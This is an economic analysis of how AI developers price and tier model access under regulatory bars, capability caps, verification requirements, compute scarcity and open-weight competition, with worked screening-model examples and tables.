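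Published work supports the general result. In *Designing Markets for Screening*, Kyriazis (2026) studies which mix of buyers an upstream institution would choose if it cared about both buyers and the seller. If the institution must respect a higher minimum valuation that excludes part of the market it would have chosen, the remaining buyers get the same quality as before, and their prices all rise by the same amount. As in the argument here, this is because conditioning on higher valuations does not change the hazard rate.

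Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2026), in *Screening and Segmenting*, find a similar pattern when they divide a market into segments in the way that most benefits buyers. Under common conditions on demand and cost, the segments have different lowest valuations but the same highest one. The seller then uses the same price schedule in every segment and adds a base fee, which is higher where the lowest valuation is higher.

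In the running example, the bar lowers the seller's profit by 6.4%, since the extra 0.04 from each remaining buyer offsets most of the loss. Kyriazis finds that average profit per buyer in the market rises with the minimum valuation. It rises in the running example too, because the buyers who leave brought the seller little profit. But total profit falls, and a developer deciding whether to oppose a rule would presumably look at the total.

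Barring the middle of the market can hurt buyers on both sides of the gap. Suppose the law bars buyers with valuations between 0.6 and 0.8. Before the bar, the seller sold low-quality versions to buyers between 0.5 and 0.6. These buyers make up 0.1 of the original market, so selling them a version of small quality q at a price of 0.5q would bring in 0.05q. But a buyer with a valuation of 0.8 values that version at 0.8q and would gain 0.3q by choosing it. The seller would therefore have to cut prices by 0.3q for everyone above 0.8, which would cost 0.06q. No other price for a low-quality version does better than break even, before counting the cost of making it. The seller therefore drops the low-quality versions, and the price of every version sold to buyers above 0.8 rises by 0.09.

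Bergemann, Heumann and Wang call this effect dilution. When the valuations just above a buyer's are missing, the gap between that buyer's valuation and the next one up adds to the rent the seller has to leave to buyers. A rule that only mid-sized companies find hard to satisfy could have this effect if small companies have low valuations and large ones have high valuations.

### Random and selective approval

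If the bar removes buyers at random, the pass rate is the same at every valuation, so R/r is one and the menu does not change. Admitting half the buyers halves the profit on each version, but this could change the menu only if offering a version has a fixed cost.

Approval is more likely to depend on valuation than to be unrelated to it. Suppose a rule admits half the market, and a buyer with valuation θ passes with probability θ. At θ = 0.7 the pass rate is 0.7, while the average pass rate among buyers with higher valuations is 0.85. The inverse hazard rate at 0.7 therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.364, and the quality offered there falls from 0.4 to 0.336. Buyers with valuations between 0.5 and 0.577, whom the seller used to serve, get no offer even if they pass.

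Under the second rule, a buyer with valuation θ passes with probability 1 − θ. The pass rate at θ = 0.7 is 0.3, and the average pass rate among buyers with higher valuations is 0.15, so the inverse hazard rate halves and quality rises to 0.55. The seller now offers versions to admitted buyers with valuations as low as one third.

Both rules leave the highest quality on the menu at 1. Under the second rule, the pass rate falls to zero at θ = 1, but some buyers with valuations arbitrarily close to 1 still pass, so the seller still offers versions with quality close to 1. The price at the top rises from 0.75 to 0.775 under the first rule and falls to 0.667 under the second, because it depends on how attractive the lower-quality versions are.

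Maskin and Riley's finding that a lower hazard rate makes the price schedule steeper applies to both rules. A pass rate that always rises with θ lowers the hazard rate at every valuation, because buyers above θ pass more often than those at θ. A pass rate that always falls with θ raises it. In the example, a quality of 0.4 costs 0.24 without a limit, 0.26 under the first rule and 0.19 under the second.

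Kyriazis finds something similar when the buyer's type does not affect the seller's costs. When the upstream institution cares more about buyers relative to the seller, it shifts the market further towards lower valuations, and a buyer with a given valuation receives a better version. Kyriazis relates this to Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's work on procurement, in which a firm of a given type keeps at least as much rent when the distribution of firm types is less favourable to the regulator.

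It is hard to say which rule a real identity check would resemble. Large companies can pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check easily because they have compliance staff and business records, and they probably value capability more than freelancers do. If so, a KYC rule that bars everyone who fails would resemble the first rule, and small customers who passed would find the options in the middle of the menu worse and more expensive. Sanctions aimed at the largest foreign technology companies would be more like the second rule.

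If the pass rate drops abruptly from 1 to 0.2 at θ = 0.7, the virtual value falls from 0.64 just below that point to 0.4 just above it. Quality cannot fall as θ rises, so the seller bunches buyers from both sides of the threshold into one version.

### Capping what unverified buyers can have

Suppose a capability cap limits unverified buyers to a quality of 0.6, and verification is independent of valuation. The buyer with θ = 0.8 chose a quality of 0.6 from the original menu, so the cap binds on unverified buyers with θ above 0.8, who now all buy that quality for 0.39. Everyone else buys what they bought before, at the same price.

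To prove this, we first let the seller offer verified and unverified buyers entirely separate menus. This gives it more freedom than it really has, so it cannot earn less. The verified buyers have the same distribution of valuations as the original market, so the seller's best menu for them is the original one.

The seller's profit from unverified buyers is the average of φ(θ)q(θ) − c(q(θ)), an expression from Maskin and Riley in which φ already allows for information rents. At each θ, the seller chooses the quality that maximizes this expression, subject to the cap of 0.6. The expression rises with q until q = 2θ − 1 and then falls, so the best choice is 2θ − 1 for buyers up to θ = 0.8 and 0.6 for everyone above.

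Quality never falls as θ rises under this plan, so there are prices at which each buyer will choose the quality the plan assigns them. Those prices are the original ones, because a buyer's rent depends only on the qualities sold to buyers with lower valuations, and those qualities are unchanged up to θ = 0.8. The best menu for unverified buyers is therefore the original menu without the qualities above 0.6. A single price list with a gate at 0.6 gives each group its best menu, so the seller gains nothing from the extra freedom and has no reason to change any price.

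The proof does not depend on the uniform distribution or on the number 0.6. If the original menu bunches some buyers, the proof still works with their average virtual value in place of φ. It also extends to several levels of approval, as long as a buyer's level is unrelated to their valuation. The seller keeps one price list, and each group chooses from it up to the highest tier it is approved to buy.

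The result is less surprising given that the seller's prices are limited by buyers' temptation to choose a lower tier, not a higher one. A gate stops buyers from moving up but leaves them free to move down, so the seller must still make each move down as unattractive as before.

The seller doesn't raise the price of the 0.6 version under the cap, even though many keen buyers now have nothing better to choose. Each version can be treated as a stack of small increments of quality, each with its own price. In the original menu, the increment at quality q costs (1 + q)/2 per unit, and every buyer with a valuation above that price takes it, including those who go on to buy much more. The increments up to 0.6 therefore have the same customers with the cap as without it. If the seller charged more for the last of these increments, it would lose the buyers around θ = 0.8, just as it would have before.

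The cap slightly reduces the surplus of the keenest unverified buyers, from 0.25 to 0.21 at θ = 1. The seller loses 6.4% of its profit from unverified buyers, whereas barring them would eliminate all of it. A developer forced to choose would much prefer a cap to a bar, at least if its capped customers don't leave for a rival with no cap.

### When verified buyers have higher valuations

The cap result fails if verification is correlated with valuation. Only verified buyers can buy the increments above 0.6, so the prices of those increments depend only on the hazard rate among verified buyers.

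Suppose no buyer with a valuation θ below 0.8 is verified, and the chance of verification rises linearly from zero at θ = 0.8 to one at θ = 1. Most verified buyers are then near the top of the market, so the seller charges more for quality above the cap of 0.6. The price per unit of the first increment above the cap rises from 0.8 to 0.867. Verified buyers with valuations between 0.8 and 0.867 therefore stay at 0.6, like unverified buyers with the same valuations. A verified buyer with θ = 0.9 gets a quality of 0.75 instead of 0.8. The top version still has a quality of 1, but its price rises from 0.75 to about 0.76.

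In this example, versions at or below the cap keep their old prices because everyone may buy them. If the seller could charge verified and unverified buyers different prices for the same version, those prices would change too, because the seller could use verification as evidence of what a buyer would pay.

Verified buyers might also have lower valuations than others, for example if they are poorly funded security volunteers. If the chance of verification is 1 − θ, the seller would like to charge about 0.73 per unit for the first increment above 0.6, less than the 0.8 it charges for the last increment below it. Some verified buyers who would otherwise have stopped a little short of 0.6 would then buy past 0.6 to get the cheaper increments. The seller can no longer set prices on the two sides of the cap separately, so a limit on the upper versions also affects the lower ones.

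### When the top version changes

With a full range of versions and no fixed costs, a limit changes the quality of the top version only if it excludes all the buyers with the highest valuations, either from the market or from that version. This is because the quality the seller chooses for the top version depends only on the highest valuation among the buyers allowed to have it. In the table, the top version's quality stays at 1 under every limit except the bar above 0.8, even though its price ranges from 0.667 to 0.79.

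*Quality Selection in Two-Sided Markets* (Light, Johari and Weintraub, 2023) studies menus with only a few versions in a model of online platforms, and notes that the standard techniques for nonlinear pricing do not carry over to them. The running example can still be solved. A seller restricted to two versions does best by offering quality 0.4 at a price of 0.24 and quality 0.8 at a price of 0.56. Buyers with θ between 0.6 and 0.8 take the first, and those with higher θ take the second. The seller can charge no more for the top version's extra quality than that version's least keen buyer would pay, so it chooses the quality that is efficient for that buyer, at θ = 0.8, rather than for the buyer at θ = 1.

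Under these conditions, barring the lowest buyers also changes the top version. If a law bars everyone below 0.7, the seller no longer needs a version suited to buyers around 0.6, so it raises the lower version to 0.55 and the upper one to 0.85. With four versions, the number of main model classes OpenAI sells, the top version rises from 0.89 to 0.925. The effect shrinks toward zero as the seller adds versions.

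A capability cap also has more effect on a short menu. Suppose a random half of the two-version seller's buyers are capped at quality 0.6. On the old menu, they could buy only the version of quality 0.4, however much they valued quality. Because many of these capped buyers would pay for higher quality, the seller improves that version almost to the cap, at 0.598, and raises its price from 0.24 to 0.39. To keep the two versions distinct, it also raises the quality of the top one from 0.8 to 0.87, at a price of 0.62. Buyers with valuations between 0.6 and 0.65 drop out because the seller no longer offers the cheaper version they used to buy. A developer with few model classes may therefore respond to a cap by building its public model close to the limit.

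## When the top tier is at risk: fixed costs, scarce computing capacity and rival sellers

With a full range of versions and no fixed costs, one eligible buyer with the highest valuation is enough to keep the top version on the menu, because the seller pays nothing to add it. A real developer has to spend money on a top tier before selling access to it, runs every tier on a limited stock of computers, and can lose customers to rivals. Whether it offers a top tier therefore depends on how many buyers are eligible for it as well as on how much the keenest would pay. The numerical examples in this section are original to this report.

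### Fixed costs

Suppose a seller has 200 "low" buyers with a valuation of 2 and 100 "high" buyers with a valuation of 3. A version of quality q again costs q²/2 per customer. The seller already offers one version and is deciding whether to add a better one. Building and running the better version costs a fixed amount, however many people buy it.

With one version, the seller earns the most by offering everyone a quality of 2 at a price of 4. It makes 2 on each of 300 customers, or 600 in total. With two versions, it sells the low buyers a quality of 1.5 for 3 and the high buyers a quality of 3 for 7.5. It makes 1.875 on each low buyer and 3 on each high buyer, for a total of 675. The top tier adds 75 in profit, so the seller builds it if building it costs less than 75.

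If a limit then bars half the high buyers, the top tier adds only 31.25. The seller would offer a tier that costs 50 to build and run if there were 100 high buyers, but would drop it if there were only 50 such buyers. The table shows the best menus for this case and two others.

| Eligible buyers | Best single version | Best pair of versions | Profit from one | Profit from two | Added by the top tier |
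|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 low, 100 high | 2 at 4 | 1.5 at 3; 3 at 7.5 | 600 | 675 | 75 |
| 200 low, 50 high | 2 at 4 | 1.75 at 3.5; 3 at 7.25 | 500 | 531.25 | 31.25 |
| 100 low, 50 high | 2 at 4 | 1.5 at 3; 3 at 7.5 | 300 | 337.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 low, 100 high, of whom 50 may buy at most a quality of 2 | 2 at 4 | 1.8 at 3.6; 3 at 7.2 | 600 | 630 | 30 |

In the third row, the limit bars a random half of all buyers. This had no effect on the menu when versions were free to add, but here it also removes the top tier. In the last row, the limit is a capability cap on half the high buyers. The cap endangers the top tier slightly more than fully barring the same buyers, because selling them the ordinary version gives the seller more reason to improve it. The seller still much prefers the cap, since it earns 600 from the single version instead of 500.

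With L low buyers and H high buyers, the top tier adds H(1 + H/L)/2 to profit, provided H is no more than 0.8L. Halving the number of high buyers cuts this gain by more than half, because with more high buyers the seller can make the low version worse and charge all of them more for the top one. With 200 low buyers, the seller needs at least 74 high buyers to cover a fixed cost of 50 for the top tier. Barring low buyers raises the gain. If the limit removes 50 of the 200 low buyers and leaves all 100 high buyers, the top tier adds about 83 instead of 75.

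High buyers who remain eligible can be better off when the seller drops the top tier. In the original menu, each had a surplus of 1.5. Without the top tier, each buys a quality of 2 for 4 and has a surplus of 2. For the market as a whole, the tier created only 25 of new value at a cost of 50, because 50 of the 75 it added to profit came out of the high buyers' surplus. These results depend on the numbers chosen and ignore benefits to people outside the sale, such as the users of software that a top model helps to secure.

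The effect of a limit also depends on whether the seller has already built the tier. Suppose 30 of the 50 is spent on building it and 20 on running it. If the limit arrives after the tier is built, the seller compares 31.25 with the running cost of 20 and keeps the tier. If the seller expects the limit beforehand, it compares 31.25 with the full 50 and doesn't build. A developer that keeps selling its top model after a new rule may therefore decide not to make the next one.

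Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 gives some idea of these costs. In the month before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. After the government learned of a way around those safeguards, the company trained another classifier within about two weeks. It also promised a team to watch for reports of new bypasses around the clock, technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing capacity for the government's own tests. An external bug bounty took over 1,000 hours of testing. Little of this work grows in proportion to the number of customers. Secure hosting and a vetting department are also fixed costs, although vetting costs depend partly on the number of applicants.

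These costs fall on different tiers. Safeguards let Anthropic sell Fable to the public, so Fable's customers have to cover their cost. Mythos needs vetting instead but no training of its own, so a rule that halved the number of approved security customers would threaten Mythos less than OpenAI's separately trained GPT-6 Cyber. Barring a large group of ordinary customers entirely would be more serious for Anthropic, because their payments help cover the cost of training the model both tiers share.

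### Scarce computing capacity

The worked menu assumes that the seller can always get more computing power at a known cost, but developers order it well in advance. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers were not keeping up with demand, so paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short.

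When capacity is fixed, every unit of computing that one customer uses is a unit that another can't have. Economists represent this with a shadow price, λ, the extra profit the seller would earn from one more unit of capacity. If each unit of quality takes one unit of computing, the seller's rule becomes

c′(q(θ)) + λ = φ(θ).

The seller treats λ as an addition to marginal cost, and λ settles at the level where customers use exactly the capacity available. If there is spare capacity, λ is zero.

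In the running example, with valuations uniform between 0 and 1, the unconstrained menu uses 0.25 units of computing per potential buyer. If the seller has only 0.16, λ is 0.2. Quality falls by 0.2 for buyers still served, buyers with valuations between 0.5 and 0.6 lose their offer, and the top version has a quality of 0.8 instead of 1. The table shows the effect of then adding a limit on buyers.

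| Situation | λ | Version for θ = 0.7 | Top version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample capacity, no limit | 0 | 0.4 at 0.24 | 1 at 0.75 |
| Scarce capacity, no limit | 0.2 | 0.2 at 0.13 | 0.8 at 0.64 |
| Scarce, bar on a random half | 0 | 0.4 at 0.24 | 1 at 0.75 |
| Scarce, bar above 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 at 0.33 | 0.8 at 0.48 |
| Scarce, bar below 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.23 at 0.16 | 0.83 at 0.67 |
| Scarce, cap of 0.6 on a random half | 0.19 | 0.21 at 0.14 | 0.81 at 0.65, verified buyers only |

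When computing capacity is scarce, barring a random half of buyers lets the seller offer the rest the full menu it would offer without a capacity limit, whereas the same restriction left the menu unchanged when capacity was ample. The top version improves from 0.8 to 1. The seller loses 44% of its profit instead of 50%, because the remaining buyers use some of the computing capacity that the others gave up.

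When capacity was not scarce, barring every buyer above θ = 0.8 made the top version worse. With scarce capacity, the top version's quality stays at 0.8, because scarcity had already lowered it to that level, and its price falls by a quarter. The buyer at θ = 0.7 gains 0.4 in quality, half from the freed capacity and half because the seller gives up less rent to keener buyers. A cap barely changes the menu, because capped buyers still use most of the computing they used before, so it frees far less capacity than a bar.

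These gains last only while capacity is fixed. A seller with fewer customers will eventually order fewer chips, though it may be locked into its existing orders for some years. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts the multibillion-dollar cloud commitments in the company's filing for its share sale with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. If many of those customers were suddenly barred, Anthropic would be paying for idle machines and would have a strong reason to offer the remaining customers more. But it could instead use the machines to train its next model, and then the remaining customers would gain nothing for the time being.

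### How Anthropic rationed Fable 5

Scarce computing capacity can change how a top tier is sold, as the launch of Fable 5 shows. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic made the model fully available on its API, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but warned that demand would be "very high, and difficult to predict." Subscribers would have it at no extra cost until 22 June, then need to buy usage credits until the company had enough capacity to make Fable a standard part of its plans.

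This timetable changed three days after the launch, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. When it returned on 1 July, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. Anthropic extended that deadline to 12 July and then to 19 July, according to the technology site Noqta. The company still intended to restore Fable permanently once it had enough capacity.

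Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and was temporarily lifting one of its usage limits. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote on 12 July that OpenAI was winning users simply because of the uncertainty over Fable.

Anthropic then dropped its plan to remove Fable from subscriptions. From 20 July, the Max plans, at $100 and $200 a month, and premium team seats included it for up to half of their usage limits. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got a single $100 credit, then had to pay by the token. The end of a temporary bonus on 20 July also cut the usage limits by 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

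The same division still held in late 2026, apart from some temporary launch offers. The June announcement had included Pro subscribers among those who would eventually get Fable back, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, they still pay separately for it.

The scarcity model fits part of this. When λ rises, the seller first withdraws its offer from the existing buyers with the lowest valuations, and Pro subscribers probably value the top model less than Max subscribers do. But a seller with ample computing capacity might also keep its best model out of the $20 plan, to give people a reason to pay $100. The best evidence that scarcity mattered is that Anthropic tied both the original cut-off and the promised return to capacity.

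Scarcity explains the July reversal less well. Anthropic's capacity probably didn't change much in the week before, but its competition did. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credited the reversal to GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps a new model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, and wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to serve its subscribers. The Decoder also pointed to Sol, which it said performed similarly at a third of the cost.

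The episode can't show whether barring some customers improves service for others, because nobody had access to the model for over two weeks. The export controls might have tested this if Anthropic had barred only foreign customers.

### Outside options that vary by buyer

A buyer who walks away from the seller in the basic model gets nothing. In reality, the buyer can use another model, and a buyer who cares more about quality usually gets more out of that one too. If u₀(θ) is the surplus type θ could get elsewhere, the participation constraint becomes

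θq(θ) − p(θ) ≥ u₀(θ).

Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, derives the best menu under constraints of this kind. Information rents no longer have to rise steadily with valuation. Buyers in the middle of the market may get no rent, or no offer, while buyers on either side are served.

Suppose, in the running example, that an open-weight model of quality k is free to everyone. (Running such a model does cost money, so this overstates the competition.) A buyer with valuation θ can then get a surplus of kθ without buying from the seller, and uses either the free model or the seller's. The seller's best response is to stop selling to buyers below θ = 1/2 + k and cut the price of every remaining version by k/2, without changing the quality of those versions.

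| Quality of the free model | Seller's customers | Lowest version sold | Top version | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None available | θ from 0.5 | close to 0 | 1 at 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | θ from 0.7 | 0.4 at 0.14 | 1 at 0.65 | 0.036 |
| 0.3 | θ from 0.8 | 0.6 at 0.24 | 1 at 0.60 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 | θ from 0.9 | 0.8 at 0.36 | 1 at 0.55 | 0.005 |

The top version keeps its quality throughout, but the number of buyers who pay for it keeps falling. A seller with fixed costs of 0.02 per potential buyer can still cover them when competing with a free model of quality 0.2, but not with one of quality 0.3, even though that model is far worse than its own.

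The equal price cuts are proportionally much larger at the bottom of the menu. A free model of quality 0.2 lowers the price of a 0.4 version by 42% and the price of the top version by 13%. Actual prices have moved in a similar way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Flagship prices do not follow this pattern, and reasoning models carry premiums averaging 31.5 times. OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026 also fit, since they were steepest for its cheapest model and left the price of its best one unchanged. Falling costs could explain some of this, but the study attributes almost none of the decline in the two lower tiers to cheaper hardware, and dates a shift to competition-driven pricing to May 2024.

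Bergemann and colleagues model this kind of competition in more detail in their conference slides. A leader with a proprietary model faces a fringe of open-source sellers who charge what their tokens cost. The fringe is cheaper, but the leader's model gains more from fine-tuning. Buyers can use both models as long as they use only one for each task. Under a standard condition on the distribution of valuations, the market divides into three groups, though any of them may be empty:

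- Buyers with the lowest θ use only the fringe.
- Buyers in the middle use only the leader. They get a "limit quality", just high enough that they have no reason to buy fringe tokens as well.
- Buyers with the highest θ get the same quality from the leader as they would if the fringe did not exist.

The simpler example above, where buyers cannot combine the two models, has no middle group. In both examples, competition does not change the quality of the top version, so it can threaten that version only by reducing what the seller earns from it.

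Usage data offer some support for the division. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, finds that closed models are used for high-value tasks and open ones for high volumes of lower-value work. Large differences in cost do not fully shift demand between them. Open-weight models can still affect the prices paid by customers who don't use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek have anchored prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who never switched. This is consistent with the participation constraint, in which a buyer's option to leave limits what the seller can charge even if the buyer stays.

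Capacity and competition can also interact. Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, study a digital seller that competes with a fringe of low-quality rivals. The seller can serve a customer at no extra cost up to a fixed amount, beyond which it must build more capacity. It holds some customers in the middle at exactly that amount, although they would use more if they bought from the fringe. To keep them, it gives them a discount that makes them better off than the rivals would. A subscription with a firm usage limit and a low price per token might be an example.

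### A limit on one seller and a limit on all

Rivals matter most when a limit applies to only one seller. Suppose again that a random half of buyers are capped at a quality of 0.6 and capacity is ample. If the capped buyers cannot buy elsewhere, those with valuations above 0.8 settle for 0.6, and the seller loses about 3% of its profit. If a rival offers the same price list without a cap, all of those buyers would do better there. The seller loses 28% of its profit if they all leave.

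They might not all leave. The keenest would gain only 0.04 by switching, and the others less, so any inconvenience outweighing that gain would keep them all. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that sellers increasingly earn their margins from such frictions, for example through interfaces and stored memory that are hard to move.

With fixed costs, a limit on one seller can also create a top tier elsewhere. Suppose a second seller has 200 low buyers and 60 high ones of its own. A top tier would add 39 to its profit and cost 50, so it offers only an ordinary version. If a law then bars 50 high buyers from the first seller and they move to the second, the same tier adds 85. The first seller closes its top tier and the second opens one. (This treats each seller as having its own customers, whom the other does not try to win.)

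If a limit applies to all sellers, each loses the barred buyers, but none loses them to a competitor, and capped buyers have less reason to switch. Buyers can still turn to open-weight models, whose developers cannot restrict access once the parameters are public. A cap set below the quality of the best open-weight model therefore does little to restrict unverified buyers and mainly moves them from sellers who could have monitored them to a model that nobody monitors.

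Customers seem to respond to limits on a single seller. *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026) reported in June that rising bills and the fight over export controls on Anthropic's models had made a cheaper, more controllable alternative look more urgent. The report is evidence of interest and doesn't measure how many customers switched. The open-weight share of usage was also rising long before the controls. It grew from between 20% and 30% in late 2024 to nearly half by August 2025, according to data from Mert Demirer and Andrey Fradkin shown by Bergemann and colleagues.

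In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months. In *Who's Afraid Of Open Source?*, the newsletter writer itsdeacon puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly level with Fable and GPT-5.6 on benchmarks. One personal newsletter is weak evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models. But the gap was small enough to matter in June, when Anthropic found that weaker models, including an open-weight one, could do what had triggered the controls.

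When open-weight models trail the top tier by some months, the seller can keep charging a premium as long as it keeps releasing better models, since each release lowers the open-weight models' relative quality. But if the gap stays the same, an open-weight model will match today's top tier within months, so limiting who may buy only delays a barred buyer's access to a given level of capability.

### Resale and distillation

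Barred buyers can also get access through eligible customers who resell the service, openly or not. The seller then sees their demand as the reseller's, so the limit removes fewer buyers from the menu than its terms imply.

In the two-type example, the seller dropped its top tier when a limit barred 50 of the 100 high buyers. If 25 of those 50 come back through resellers and the seller collects its full price for each, the tier adds 51.56 and again covers its cost of 50. The seller would then depend on sales the rule was meant to stop, which gives it a financial reason not to check carefully whom its customers are serving. The penalties for being caught and the harm its model might do give it reasons to check.

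Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, also affects the menu, because a barred buyer can get a better model from someone else instead of returning to the original seller. In the running example, if distillation raises the quality of the free model from 0.2 to 0.3, the seller loses a third of its customers and about half of its profit. Closing the accounts used for distillation afterwards does not reverse this, because the new model works without them.

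When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to distil its models to train competing ones in authoritarian countries. It therefore sends requests that its classifiers flag as distillation to a weaker model. Prices alone would be a poor defence, because someone collecting outputs to train a rival model is willing to pay for a great many tokens from the best model available, and so looks like an unusually keen customer.

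## Verification as a cost to buyers and as information for the seller

To become eligible for a permission tier, a buyer must apply, which takes time and paperwork and means giving up some privacy. The seller also learns who the buyer is. The seller may offer a better deal to make up for the burden of applying, since otherwise fewer buyers will apply, and may use the information to charge different groups different prices. The numerical results in this section are derived here unless credited to a paper.

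### What applicants must supply

Anthropic asks everyone who applies for its cybersecurity tiers to describe their security work and prove their identity. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they have certain security controls. OpenAI may ask organisations about their security capabilities and planned work. It requires individuals to pass an identity check and use a stricter login, including a certified physical security key.

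| Tier | Evidence | Security requirements | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Identity; description of the work | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced every seven days | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | The same, plus proof of an established testing team or firm | Phishing-resistant login, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
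| Anthropic: Specialized Access | The same, plus authority to test critical systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | None |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue, individuals | Identity; age of 18 or over | Paid plan, strict login setting, physical security key | None given |
| OpenAI: Daybreak, organisations | Security capabilities, intended work, trust information | For GPT-6 Cyber, approved network addresses | None given |

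Most of these costs are the same whether the customer buys a thousand tokens or a billion, so they deter small users most. An established penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one credential, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and supply a recent client reference or similar document. A one-person firm without a credential is therefore excluded, however much it is willing to spend.

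Data retention could deter other buyers, such as firms that have promised their clients never to store their data elsewhere, because Anthropic keeps data from everyone in its programme unless they have an exemption. Delay matters most to buyers with urgent work, such as a company under attack, which may find a two-day wait too long. Customers who get Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

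Applicants may also lose access they already have. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue customers because of a fault in its verification process, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed check.

Neither company publishes how many people give up or never apply. Anthropic attributes the slow Red Team reviews to high demand, so people still apply for that tier despite the verification process. But the queue includes only people who decided that applying was worthwhile.

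### Why a hidden cost can improve the menu

In the basic screening model, the seller leaves the lowest buyer it serves with no surplus, because that buyer has no better alternative. This no longer works if buyers must spend something to take part and the seller cannot see how much. Rochet and Stole (2003), in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, survey models in which each buyer has a valuation θ and a hidden cost of participating. A buyer takes part only if its surplus from the menu, u(θ), is at least as large as this cost.

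Let G(u) be the share of buyers with a cost no greater than u. The seller's profit is then

∫ G(u(θ)) × [θq(θ) − c(q(θ)) − u(θ)] f(θ) dθ.

The term in square brackets is the profit from a buyer who takes part. Leaving buyers more surplus reduces that profit but increases the number who take part. Raising all prices slightly would drive away some buyers at every valuation, whereas in the basic model it would drive away only those at the bottom of the menu.

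Rochet and Stole's sharpest results assume that valuations are uniformly distributed, costs are unrelated to valuations, and the logarithm of G is concave. Under these assumptions, every version is at least as good as in Mussa and Rosen's menu, and none exceeds the efficient quality. The menu approaches Mussa and Rosen's as the costs shrink to zero. The original paper, *Nonlinear Pricing with Random Participation* (Rochet and Stole, 2002), finds that the top version remains efficient, and that either the buyer with the lowest valuation also gets the efficient quality or the seller sells a range of low-valuation buyers the same version.

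Efficiency at the bottom is surprising because the seller in the basic model degrades the lowest version most, to reduce the rent of every buyer above. When buyers have hidden costs, the seller could achieve the same reduction by raising all its prices slightly. But it has already set prices at a level where a small rise would gain nothing, so degrading the lowest buyer's version gains nothing either. Bunching, where different buyers get the same version, occurs when this logic would give some buyers a worse version than buyers who value quality less, which they would refuse. In Rochet and Stole's numerical example, small costs lead to bunching and only large ones make the lowest version efficient. Ordinary paperwork is probably a small enough cost to lead to bunching.

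Now suppose that a KYC rule makes verification necessary for every version in the running example. Verification costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, unrelated to valuation. The seller's best menu must satisfy

q′(θ) = 3 − q(θ)²/(2u(θ)), with q(1) = 1.

The solution is q(θ) = (3θ − 1)/2 for buyers with θ above 1/3, who receive a surplus of ¾(θ − 1/3)² before paying the cost of verification. The remaining third of the market gets no offer and forms the bunch at the bottom.

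| Valuation θ | Version without the rule | Version with the rule | Surplus before verification cost | Share who verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | 0.1 at 0.037 | 0.003 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 at 0.11 | 0.4 at 0.187 | 0.053 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 at 0.39 | 0.7 at 0.397 | 0.163 | 49% |
| 1 | 1 at 0.75 | 1 at 0.667 | 0.333 | All |

If the seller had kept its old menu, only 27% of buyers at θ = 0.8 and 75% at θ = 1 would have verified. Changing the menu raises the seller's profit from 0.028 to 0.033, still far below the 0.083 it earned without the rule. A buyer at θ = 1 who can verify for less than 0.083 is better off than before. Buyers as a whole still lose almost half their surplus, because many stay away and the rest spend part of their gain on verification.

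When an outside authority fixed the pass rates, approving keener buyers more often made the middle of the menu worse. Keener buyers also pass more often here, but the middle improves because the seller can now influence the pass rate by offering buyers a better deal. The seller chooses the same menu as it would if an authority approved buyers with probability 1 − θ.

The result depends heavily on costs being unrelated to valuation. Suppose that in the earlier market, with equal numbers of buyers at θ = 0.6 and θ = 1, the buyers at θ = 1 are large companies that already hold every certificate and can verify for free. The others have verification costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.3. To attract any of the others, the seller must leave them some surplus, and the large companies could then get at least as much by choosing the same version. The seller earns more by dropping the lower version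 and raising the top price from 0.92 to 1. A KYC rule that is easy for large firms and hard for small ones could therefore remove the cheap version, even for small buyers who would have passed verification.

### When only the top tier needs verification

Anthropic and OpenAI require these verification checks only for their permission tiers, so a buyer weighs the burden of applying against only the extra surplus from the higher tier.

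That extra surplus can be small. With a capability cap of 0.6 in the running example, an unverified buyer at θ = 1 gets a surplus of 0.21, compared with 0.25 from the top version. A check that cost the buyer more than 0.04 would therefore leave the top tier without customers at its existing price. The seller could cut the price, but only by up to 0.04 before it earned less on the top version than on the capped one. If verification costs every buyer more than 0.08, no price can make the top tier worth offering.

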